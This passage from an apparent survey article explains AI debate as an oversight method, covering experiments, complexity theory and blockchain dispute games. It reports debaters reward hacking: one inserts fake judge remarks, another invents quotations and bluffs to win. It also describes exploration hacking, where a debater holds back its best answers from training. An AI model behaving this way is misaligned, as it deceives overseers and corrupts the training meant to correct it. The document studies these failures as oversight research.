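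When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she was doing this about 90% of the time. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

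Training rewarded Alice for honesty. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed her to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and she ended up solving the problems properly. They instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them, so by the end he rarely conceded. Against a judge that Kenton and colleagues had deliberately weakened, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his claims in capital letters.

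A zero-sum game gives Bob no reason to concede. This is harmless in the theorem, where a perfect judge ignores bluffs, but it could ruin the training in this experiment. In early runs, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate until Kenton and colleagues set a word limit. They tested limits of up to 150 words and warn that a critique may then be too short to explain a subtle error. They think that without such restrictions, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge.

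Hammond and Adam-Day also trained provers for interactive proofs on tasks with exactly checkable answers in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025). One task was the earlier problem of deciding whether two graphs differ by more than their labels. Their verifier is a neural network that learns what to ask instead of following the classical procedure. Good results therefore show that the verifier can handle the provers it meets in training and testing, whereas the classical guarantee covers every possible prover.

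### Adding a rebuttal

In theory, each extra statement moves debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the first experiments on this, by Parrish and others in 2022, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates between people significantly improved judges' accuracy on questions about stories, according to Kenton and colleagues. Later experiments have mostly compared a single critique with a critique followed by a rebuttal.

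In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this by building part of the game tree. For each question, a language model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or more than 52,000 texts in total. A weaker model judged the resulting debates. The group could then calculate, without any training, what would happen if each player chose the best of several options.

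| Experiment | Effect of adding a rebuttal to a critique |
|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues, three pairings that gained from debate | None measurable; 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same |
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | More reliable verdicts and more accurate solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment, programming and visual puzzles | More accurate solutions |
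| Arcadia Alignment, formal proofs in Lean | Less accurate solutions |

An extra round sometimes helps, often makes no difference, and can do harm. This is consistent with the theorem about rounds, which doesn't imply a benefit on every task. Under optimal play, a rebuttal adds nothing when Bob can expose the error in one statement. If a program is wrong, he can name an input on which it fails, provided the judge can recognise the wrong output. If a written solution contains a false step, he can point to it.

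Where the rebuttal helped, the reason may have had little to do with the hierarchy. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by not letting it reason before answering and by limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob's bluffs easily swayed this judge when he had the last word, and it relied more on the mathematics once Alice could rebut him. An ideal judge would have checked Bob's invented quotations without her help. To test the theorem's prediction, experimenters would need problems where the rebuttal matters even to a judge who makes no mistakes, such as finding a node within two links of every other node in an enormous network.

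Arcadia Alignment also tested whether the critic has to play well. Adding a critic usually made the chosen solutions more accurate, but letting the critic pick its best critique instead of a random one made no measurable difference. This is surprising if debate works as it does in the theorem, where one badly chosen reply can lose the game. However, most of the results come from only 28 questions, and the group says its method can't detect small effects. The critic may also matter more when the solver has had more training in fooling the judge.

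Large-scale training already uses a method similar to debates of this length. Li and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models for mathematical reasoning by having one model critique a proof and another critique the critique. With the proof itself, that makes three statements, as in a debate at the third level of the hierarchy. The comparison is exact only if the models have opposite aims. A critic rewarded for accuracy has no reason to attack a correct proof, so it lacks the incentive that led Kenton and colleagues' Bob to bluff. But the developer then needs another way to tell which critiques are accurate, and debate is supposed to remove that need.

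### Judges who start with mistaken beliefs

Irving and colleagues had worried about judges with strong opinions, but the judges in the 2023 experiment on stories had none before each debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied judges with opposing beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and concluded that debate was promising for contested subjects.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known subjects in science and technology. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, then read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three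 turns of at most 100 words. The last column gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the protocol had no effect.

| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| People in groups | Debate with weighted voting | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
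| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

The improvement for individual people is encouraging but hard to interpret. Their accuracy started below 50%, so a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised it to about 50%. That would account for more than half of the observed rise. The people in the consultancy experiment started at 51%, so guessing could not have improved their accuracy. But Carro and colleagues found that judges who felt very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, which wouldn't happen if everyone were guessing.

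Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence for their claim that the benefit carried over to related topics.

The group result supports a 2018 suggestion by Irving and colleagues to combine several judges and give the better ones more weight. The same approach didn't significantly help groups of language models. When similar models discussed a debate among themselves, a lone model with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone model with the wrong answer was to correct it. This matters for training because developers need far more verdicts than people can supply and usually rely on models as judges.

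### Why a test set can't confirm PSPACE

The claim that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE covers questions of every length. A test set, such as Elasky and colleagues' 976 programming problems, contains a fixed number of questions. A table could list all the answers, as it could for the positions in ordinary chess, so complexity theory can't classify the set.

A perfect score would not prove the claim. If a judge made no errors on 976 problems, its error rate on similar ones could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The theorem also has to hold for the hardest question of each length, which a random sample would probably miss. A wrong verdict wouldn't refute the theorem, because the honest debater might have overlooked a winning move. Ruling that out requires searching the game tree, which is practical for a few pixels but not for a debate in English. The judge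 may also have been unsuited to the problem, since the theorem guarantees only that a suitable judge exists.

The answers that a test set marks as correct can be unreliable too. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a follow-up to Elasky and colleagues' paper, describes abandoning three datasets because their answers were of poor quality. If a debate exposes a real flaw in a solution that the dataset marks as correct, a judge who rightly rejects the solution is scored as wrong.

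An experiment closer to the theorem would use quantified formulas of increasing length, keep the judge the same, and give the debaters more rounds as the formulas grew. If the judge's accuracy stayed high with debate but fell to chance without it, that would be good evidence that those debaters could play well at those lengths. It would not show what happens with longer formulas, where finding a winning move could become too hard.

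We can also learn little from debate experiments about how debate compares with other oversight methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols. Comparing debate with amplification, for instance, would require testing both on the same questions with the same models and the same amount of human help.

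## Dispute games used to check outsourced computation

People already use competing provers and a weak judge to check computations that somebody else has run. The provers are ordinary computers, and the dispute is always over whether a given program produces a given result.

### Refereed delegation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client who rents computing power and can't redo the work. The client gives the same program to two or more servers. If their results differ, the client acts as judge in a dispute between them and is certain to get the right answer as long as one server is honest. Canetti and colleagues call this refereed delegation.

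The dispute is a version of the midpoint protocol in which the servers send hashes instead of complete configurations. A hash is a short string computed from everything in a computer's memory, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different memory states with the same hash. The client asks both servers for the hash of their memory at the midpoint of the computation. If the hashes differ, the servers had already diverged, so the client looks for the divergence in the first half. Otherwise, it looks in the second half.

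If the program takes 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion), the client can find a single step before which the servers agree and after which they disagree in 40 rounds. With 256-bit hashes, each server sends 1,280 bytes in those rounds. The client then runs that one step, using the contents of the few memory cells it reads. A server can prove what those cells contained with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. If the memory has 2³⁰ cells, the proof for one cell is 30 hashes long.

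As in doubly-efficient debate, an honest server only has to run the program and keep some records, so the method covers only computations that the servers can run. Here, dishonest servers must also have limited computing power, because a server with unlimited power could find two memory states with the same hash.

Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol for circuits with few layers. This protocol extends Feige and Kilian's algebraic techniques and doesn't rely on hashes.

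If the client used Kol and Raz's protocol instead, a computation of 2⁴⁰ successive steps would become a circuit with about 2⁴⁰ layers. Their formula gives a total of about 10¹² bits for one exchange, 1,000 for four exchanges and 2 for 40 exchanges, each multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes both groups' protocols as simpler and significantly more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover.

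### A blockchain as the judge

Optimistic rollups apply the same idea to financial transactions. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a shared record that many computers maintain by repeating every calculation, which makes it reliable but slow and expensive. A rollup processes transactions elsewhere, publishes them on Ethereum and posts an assertion about the result. If somebody posts a conflicting assertion before a deadline, a program on Ethereum resolves the dispute. Otherwise, the original assertion becomes final.

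*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute system for Arbitrum One, one of the largest optimistic rollups. The system went live on 12 February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). The table gives its main rules, with deposits in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency.

| Question | Rule on Arbitrum One |
|---|---|
| Who may post or challenge assertions? | Anyone, whereas the old system had an approved list |
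| What is the deposit for an assertion? | 3,600 ETH, or about $9.2 million at October 2024 prices |
| What are the further deposits in a dispute? | 555 ETH and 79 ETH |
| How long do challengers have? | About a week |
| How long can a dispute add? | About another week |
| What happens to the deposits? | The honest side gets its money back and the other side loses everything |

The deposit is large mainly to make delay expensive. A dispute holds up everyone who is withdrawing money from the rollup. In October 2024, Arbitrum calculated that a one-week delay to all $3.4 billion then on Arbitrum One would cost users about $3.27 million in lost returns. An attacker who posts a false assertion loses nearly three times that amount.

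In the debate theorem, moves have no deadlines and nobody can stop Bob from speaking. On a blockchain, however, an attacker may be able to keep an honest party's messages out of the record for a while. Without such interference, an honest party can make all its moves in several hours, using at most about 60 transactions, so most of the week is a safety margin.

### An attacker with many accounts

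Arbitrum's first system let each party join only one dispute at a time. An attacker could therefore back a false assertion with one account and the true assertion with several others. Those other accounts could then deliberately lose to the first, one after another and as slowly as possible. With ten accounts and a one-week challenge period, the attacker could delay the result for about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore restricted participation to a small group of well-known organisations.

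The attack works because a party can lose while defending the right answer. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* says that Canetti and colleagues' protocol "doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars". AI debate has the same weakness, since one debate shows only who won. Adding more parties to refereed delegation doesn't solve the problem efficiently. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that the original method for many servers is guaranteed to eliminate only one server per search, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts could force about 1,000 searches.

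BoLD makes each party commit to a hash tree covering every state in the computation, as well as the final result. When a party splits its claim in half, the midpoint must match the tree, and the party can feasibly find only one that does. A saboteur who commits to the true history therefore can't defend it with false midpoints. If the saboteur stops replying, any other honest party can take over. The honest side needs only one deposit on the true history, however many false histories the attacker posts.

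Alvarez and colleagues compare this with other designs. The table is based on the assumptions that an attacker makes eight deposits and that a challenge period lasts a week.

| Design | Longest delay | Honest side's costs grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Old Arbitrum, one dispute per party at a time | About 16 weeks | Number of attackers |
| Old Arbitrum, all disputes at once | 2 weeks | Number of attackers × number of honest parties |
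| Knockout tournament between assertions | 5 weeks | Logarithm of the number of attackers |
| BoLD | 2 weeks | Number of attackers |

The figures for the tournament and BoLD apply to versions in which the parties hash every state, which is impractical for very long computations. For 2⁵⁵ steps, the parties could first hash one state in every 2²⁵, which takes about a billion hashes, and then examine the disputed stretch of 2²⁵ steps in full. Arbitrum uses three such levels and allows for up to 2⁶⁹ steps.

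An attacker can start many disputes at the finer levels, so each level requires its own deposit. Arbitrum set the deposits so that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even when Ethereum's fees are very high. Its FAQ gives the ratio as 10. A ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH.

Defenders get their costs back, but their reward is only 1% of what the attacker loses. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that a larger reward could backfire because an attacker could also place the honest deposits and collect the reward.

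### Who checks when nothing is wrong

Arbitrum One's validators post an assertion about once an hour, or nearly 9,000 a year. Alvarez and colleagues describe a run without challenges as typical, but this was their expectation before launch, not a measured dispute rate. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* follows a dispute through all three levels down to a single step, using events from a test network, where the money is not real.

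Even a measured rate would be hard to interpret, because a year without disputes could mean either that the deposits had deterred every attacker or that nobody was checking. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the system depends on at least one honest validator who is watching and has a reason to act. But checking costs money and usually earns nothing while every assertion is correct, a problem blockchain economists call the verifier's dilemma.

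Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, study schemes that pay people to run the computation whether or not there is a dispute. The difficulty is that one operator can run it once and claim payment under many names. Let c be the cost of running the computation and d the cost of claiming under one more name. If the total reward doesn't fall as more names join, an arrangement in which every operator uses one name is stable only if the number of operators, A, satisfies

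A ≤ 1 + 2d/c

Anchuri and colleagues calculate that A could be at most 2 on Arbitrum One with the default settings. Making each claimant prove knowledge of a record 16 times as long would raise the limit to 29, because extra names would then cost more.

Software faults are another problem. L2BEAT, a website that monitors rollups, reports that in December 2025 the operators of the rollup BOB had to settle a result by hand because of a bug in its proof system. In September 2026 BOB went back to disputes between approved parties. L2BEAT also found that the dispute game on another rollup, Phala, crashes because the program it relies on doesn't include Phala in its list of chains.

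*Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system*, by Optimism, the organisation behind another family of rollups, describes flaws that an audit found in January 2026. Optimism says it assumes such bugs exist, so it monitors disputes and keeps the power to cancel them or restrict who can take part. People with such powers can correct a faulty judge, but users then have to trust those people.

These faults also show that bisection can establish only who followed the agreed program. If the program is wrong, an honest party who follows it will win with the wrong result.

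### Disputes about training a neural network

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. A client pays several companies to train a model and wants to know that they used the specified data and did all the work. Hashing the model after every training step would be the obvious method, but each hash of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds on the computer used in the paper's tests.

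Verde instead has the companies save occasional checkpoints and narrows a dispute in two phases:

1. The referee compares the hashes of the checkpoints and finds the first interval where they differ. The companies rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints and repeat the process until they reach a single training step.
2. The companies send hashes for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where they differ, then checks its place in the model, its inputs and, if necessary, its output.

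If training takes a million steps and the companies save 100 checkpoints at each stage, they rerun 10,000 steps and then 100, about 1% of the original work. Binary search would require less data, but Arun and colleagues found it more efficient to send all the hashes at once because there are so few. They estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

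Honest companies can still disagree because of rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1 if the computer works from left to right. If it adds the last two numbers first, it gets −99,999,999, which it rounds to −100,000,000, and the total is 0. Graphics chips differ in how they divide long sums among their processors, so two honest companies could send different hashes, and the referee might reject one for cheating.

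Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, the chip can still compute different entries of the result in parallel, but it has to add up the terms of each entry in sequence. This slows the work down:

| Model | Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
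| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Answering | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

In the third row, paying two companies would cost about 3.3 times as much as ordinary training by one. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof from a single company would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation. But their library worked only with 32-bit numbers and one chip per company, while developers of large models use many chips at once and often use lower precision.

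### How far the comparison with AI debate goes

Refereed delegation shows that bisection works for provers with limited computing power when every step has one right answer and at least one prover is honest. The honest prover runs the program and compares hashes, which takes no skill at finding flaws, so its opponent can't hide an error in an obfuscated argument. In an AI debate, however, one debater may know that the other's conclusion is false without having a correct version of the argument to compare it with.

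The honest server must also be independent of the dishonest one. If both give the same wrong result, no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues warn that companies using the same data centre could suffer related faults. Debaters in AI debate are often copies of the same model, so they may share mistakes too.

None of these systems tests a judge who misunderstands the last step or can be persuaded to give the wrong verdict. They also avoid disputed concepts. RepOps could make honest companies agree by fixing the order of additions, because any fixed order would do. If two careful people disagree about whether a contract clause is fair, choosing one person's view as the standard would make the verdict repeatable but not necessarily right.

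A computation of 2⁴⁰ steps is as sensitive to a single error as the arguments that Li and colleagues rule out. A client can still rely on the computation because a machine can check the disputed step exactly.

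## What worst-case theorems can show about real oversight

The theorem that perfect debaters can settle every PSPACE problem doesn't by itself show that debate can oversee real systems. Irving and colleagues, who offer the theorem only as an analogy, list three further hopes:

1. At equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
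2. Training by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, gets close to an equilibrium and stays there.
3. At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

The theorem supports the first hope if the judge follows a suitable program, but it has no bearing on the second. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a liar that appears by chance. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, adds the problem of exploration hacking, where a debater holds back its best answer so that training can't reinforce it. Such a debater isn't trying to win, so results about optimal play don't cover it.

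### What machines can compute

In the discussion of Hubinger's ranking of oversight methods, one commenter argued that theorems about equilibrium can't establish that any real system is safe:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, methods such as debate and amplification would solve problems outside P.
3. Therefore nobody can build a machine that plays the equilibrium strategies.
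4. The existing arguments for the safety of these methods are about equilibrium strategies.
5. Therefore those arguments don't show that a system people could actually train would be safe.

Lechner and colleagues defend something close to the first premise. They cite the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a classical or quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. They conclude that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. The second premise is less secure for debate than for amplification. Theorists have proved that EXP, which amplification reaches, is larger than P, but they have not proved this for PSPACE.

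Rohin Shah replied that P in these theorems stands for whatever a person can do. On that reading, the first premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is far less plausible. Shah added that the literal reading is no more plausible, because if people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing outside it, machines could never do anything that people couldn't.

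The commenter still thought that AI might give only a polynomial speedup over people. Even then, oversight could matter a great deal. If a person needed the square of the machine's time, work that took the machine a million steps would take the person a trillion.

Hubinger accepted that arguments about equilibrium may not apply to real models. He didn't think this counted against the methods, because researchers could look for guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. Doubly-efficient debate provides a partial answer. Its honest debater needs only polynomial time, so the third step of the argument fails for this protocol. However, the honest debater still has to follow its strategy without mistakes.

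Lechner and colleagues suggest that AI systems get around worst-case hardness by learning which inputs occur in practice. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is reassuring for AI systems that answer ordinary questions, but less so for debate, where an opponent helps choose the positions a debater faces. A dishonest Alice can steer the argument towards cases unlike any Bob saw in training, and he can lose the debate with one bad reply.

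### Questions of a fixed size

Shah's objection that nobody can multiply a trillion numbers applies to every problem in P once the input is long enough, even sorting a list. Knowing that a problem is in P also doesn't provide an algorithm for it. For example, a program can print a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in constant time because it can contain the proof, but nobody could have written that program until the 1990s. Similarly, a suitable judge for the debate theorem can exist without anyone knowing how to write it.

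Recht (2026) argues in *Galactus the Devourer* that computer science never managed to define efficiency rigorously. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds found an algorithm for pairing up as many points in a network as possible. He wanted to call it efficient but had no precise meaning for the word, so he settled for "good". Recht thinks complexity theorists have since become absorbed in puzzles created by their own models and have forgotten the practical problem. Researchers who rank oversight methods by complexity class could likewise lose sight of the practical problem of overseeing AI.

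But fixed sizes weaken the argument that real debaters can't play perfectly. Computers regularly solve small cases of problems that may be outside P. A quantified formula with 30 variables has about a billion combinations of values, so an ordinary computer can search them all and play the formula game perfectly. A person could never do that search by hand but can evaluate the formula once at the end. Debate would therefore help this person even if P equalled PSPACE. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and the debaters could no longer search them all.

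For a question of known size, the useful part of a theorem is the protocol and the exact resources it requires. The bound for cross-examination, log(size) + 3 bits, has no hidden constants, so we can calculate how much a judge would have to read for a particular circuit. We can't calculate this from the result that debate equals PSPACE.

### Ideas the judge can't grasp

Some ideas may be too hard for a judge to understand. One critic of debate imagined travelling back to 1800 and having to convince somebody that you had played the video game Fortnite that morning. You would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet. The critic suspected that a judge would be unable to understand some concepts, perhaps including string theory, however finely the debaters broke them down.

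The critic withdrew this objection in principle after discussing it with Shah. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole explanation, because a debate follows only one path through it. A judge who is good enough at assessing single steps could therefore settle questions about concepts far beyond their understanding. The critic still expected problems in practice with ideas that would take generations to explain.

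Irving and colleagues give an example in which this works. Two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The dispute narrows to this inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. The judge doesn't need to know what a functor is to see that the conclusion follows.

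The judge can check that inference by its form alone. But someone in 1800 could follow a valid argument about electricity and have no way to tell whether its premises were true. A judge who doesn't know what a word means may also fail to notice when a debater changes its meaning, as in the debate about the iceberg.

Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate in practice. They leave open whether people meet that threshold. The theorem suggests that the computational part of the threshold is low, because a judge who can evaluate a formula can judge a debate about any PSPACE problem. It provides no comparable standard for judging whether a premise is true or a contract clause is fair.

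If single judges are not accurate enough, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote. Suppose each of 11 judges is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if a shared bias leads them all to make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. AISI says that people's biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges.

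The critic also worried that judges might stop too soon. Suppose both debaters know that the accepted theory of physics is wrong. The dishonest one can argue within that theory and sound sensible, while the honest one has to introduce a new theory. Shah pointed out that the honest debater can start by showing inconsistencies in the old theory and bring in the new one gradually. Shah and the critic agreed that debate depends on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues started from the assumption that it is.

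### Questions that the debaters can't answer

The theorem covers problems with a definite answer that perfect debaters can find. Many important questions are not like this. For example, whether a new policy would do more good than harm depends on how the world reacts to it, and there may be no way to find that out except to wait and see.

Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, suppose the debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win a long board game, and Alice says 100 is too few. They then play, with Bob trying to win within the limit and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob succeeds, he has refuted her. If he fails and both played perfectly, she was right.

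With imperfect players, Alice might win only because Bob missed a quick win. Irving and colleagues also warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but they might miss cases where a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't show this.

AISI notes that the current theorems guarantee nothing when a question has no perfect answer, so "the debate could output anything". It suggests trying to prove that debaters are honest, meaning they give their best guess, even when nobody can prove the guess is correct. It tentatively defines a model as honest if no small circuit can tell the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. If a simple test could identify the model's mistakes, the model could have used that test to avoid them.

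### Learning from the judge's verdicts

A winning strategy may exist that the debaters cannot learn. In Lechner and colleagues' model, Alice answers a series of T questions, and the debaters learn only from the judge's verdicts. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face. A wrong answer from Alice counts as a mistake, whatever the verdict.

One result concerns how to score Bob. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and Alice can support her answer with one of two arguments. One is conclusive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says. With the other, the judge accepts Bob's reply. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so there is a 1 in 4 chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If Bob then agrees with her, she wins and has no reason to change, so she repeats the mistake every round. Her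 average number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/4, compared with at most 1.5 if Bob always disagrees.

If Bob aims only to minimise his worst-case losses, he might not disagree. In the worst case, Alice is right and has the conclusive argument every time, so every strategy loses all T debates and none is better by that standard. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, which they call regret. Ordinary training rewards each win, so it already gives Bob some reason to disagree.

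Even when debaters minimise regret, competing debaters can keep making mistakes that cooperating debaters would avoid. Suppose there is one special question whose answer the debaters don't know, and an endless supply of numbered questions whose answer is always no. For each numbered question, Alice has to guess a new one-bit password, and if she guesses wrong, Bob can make the judge say yes. On T new numbered questions, she loses at least half the time on average. If she also answers the special question at random every time it comes up, her worst-case result is no worse, so this strategy is still optimal in the worst case. But if the special question comes up all T times, she is wrong about T/2 times, while debaters who cooperate to avoid mistakes are wrong at most once.

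The weakness is the worst-case standard. An Alice who remembered the judge's first verdict on the special question would also count as optimal, and she would make only one mistake. The example shows that opposition doesn't guarantee learning, though learning may still occur.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But in their model, cooperating debaters both want to give correct answers, and developers can't reward correct answers directly because they don't know which ones are correct. Debate is meant for systems that may not share the developer's aims, so assuming cooperation assumes much of what oversight is supposed to achieve.

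The results on mistaken judges are more worrying. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic cooperating debaters can be forced to make when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, then for some sets of possible judges every learner makes at least a constant multiple of kd mistakes. Lechner and colleagues give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any set of judges.

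In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k false labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. If 1% of the labels are false, the learner's error rate approaches 1%. In debate with d = 10, if 1% of the verdicts are false, the error rate could stay at around 10%, up to a constant factor. The rates differ because a debater who gets a false verdict never sees a right answer that could correct it.

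This theorem shows that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained model. But it, too, is a worst-case result, about sets of judges that Lechner and colleagues constructed for the proof, and it doesn't predict what happens with a typical model. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training with a weaker judge that made mistakes still improved the solver's accuracy.

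### Results that depend on unproved conjectures

The debate theorem itself assumes nothing unproved, but some of the conclusions people draw from it do:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Perfect debaters can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE | Nothing unproved |
| They can settle problems that the judge couldn't settle alone | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Without an oracle, each extra round lets debates settle more problems | The polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse |
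| Bob can't find the flaw in the obfuscated argument about primes | Factoring is hard for ordinary computers |
| Any checker needs many human judgements on some trees of subclaims | Nothing unproved, but human judgement must be a black box |

Nobody had proved P ≠ PSPACE by early December 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH was the conjecture that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) credits the discovery to an internal Claude model and reports that the proof has a version in Lean. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook,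 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

Fortnow explains the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes this many steps:

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute ETH. With a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent for 2¹⁰⁰ variables is still about 0.66n. The running time is therefore far above polynomial, so the refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

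Theorists had used ETH to show that many other problems are hard, for example that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people would need exponential time. That result has lost its support, but Fortnow points out that the conclusion may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. It doesn't help with finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, where the best method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or with finding the shortest tour of n cities, which takes about 2ⁿ. Turning these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

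The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the debate theorem or the main reason for thinking that debate helps a polynomial-time judge. ETH implies P ≠ NP, which implies P ≠ PSPACE, but these two weaker conjectures could still be true even though ETH is false. 3-SAT formulas also lack the alternation of "there is" and "for all" that makes quantified formulas complete for PSPACE. Still, researchers had trusted ETH enough to base a large body of work on it, so its failure is some reason for caution about other unproved claims of hardness.

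The new algorithm would not help a real judge or debater. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound simply tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. A result can therefore overturn a central conjecture about growth rates without changing anything for inputs of practical size.

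Oversight often depends on how hard particular cases are, rather than on the worst case. An obfuscated argument works only if Bob cannot find a particular flaw with the computing power he has. P ≠ PSPACE would not imply that he can't, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in nearly every case. If P = PSPACE were proved, Bob might still be unable to find the flaw, because the resulting algorithm could be as impractical as the new one for 3-SAT.

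### Whether impossibility results transfer better

AISI asks for impossibility results as well as guarantees. In the existing proof for prover-estimator debate, Bob's algorithm takes exponential time. AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable, for example, and invites researchers to prove that it is or find a counterexample.

In one respect, negative results apply to real systems more readily than positive ones. If perfect debaters can't settle a question, weaker ones can't settle it reliably either, but a proof that perfect debaters can doesn't imply that weaker ones can. For example, no amount of training will let debaters reliably settle Meyer and Stockmeyer's problem about search patterns.

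Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* proves a limit of this kind for a group of N agents, including people, that has to reach approximate agreement on M objectives with high probability. Once M or N is large enough, the agents must communicate a substantial amount, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. The limit therefore also applies to real agents, which have less computing power than ideal ones. But the theorem is about agreement on all M objectives, so developers could avoid much of the communication by requiring agreement on only a few.

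Other impossibility results have failed to transfer. Sipser and Fortnow's oracle result suggested a limit on interactive proofs that does not exist without the oracle. The lower bounds based on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) lost their support when the hypothesis failed. Li and colleagues' lower bound treats human judgement as a black box, so it may not apply to people.

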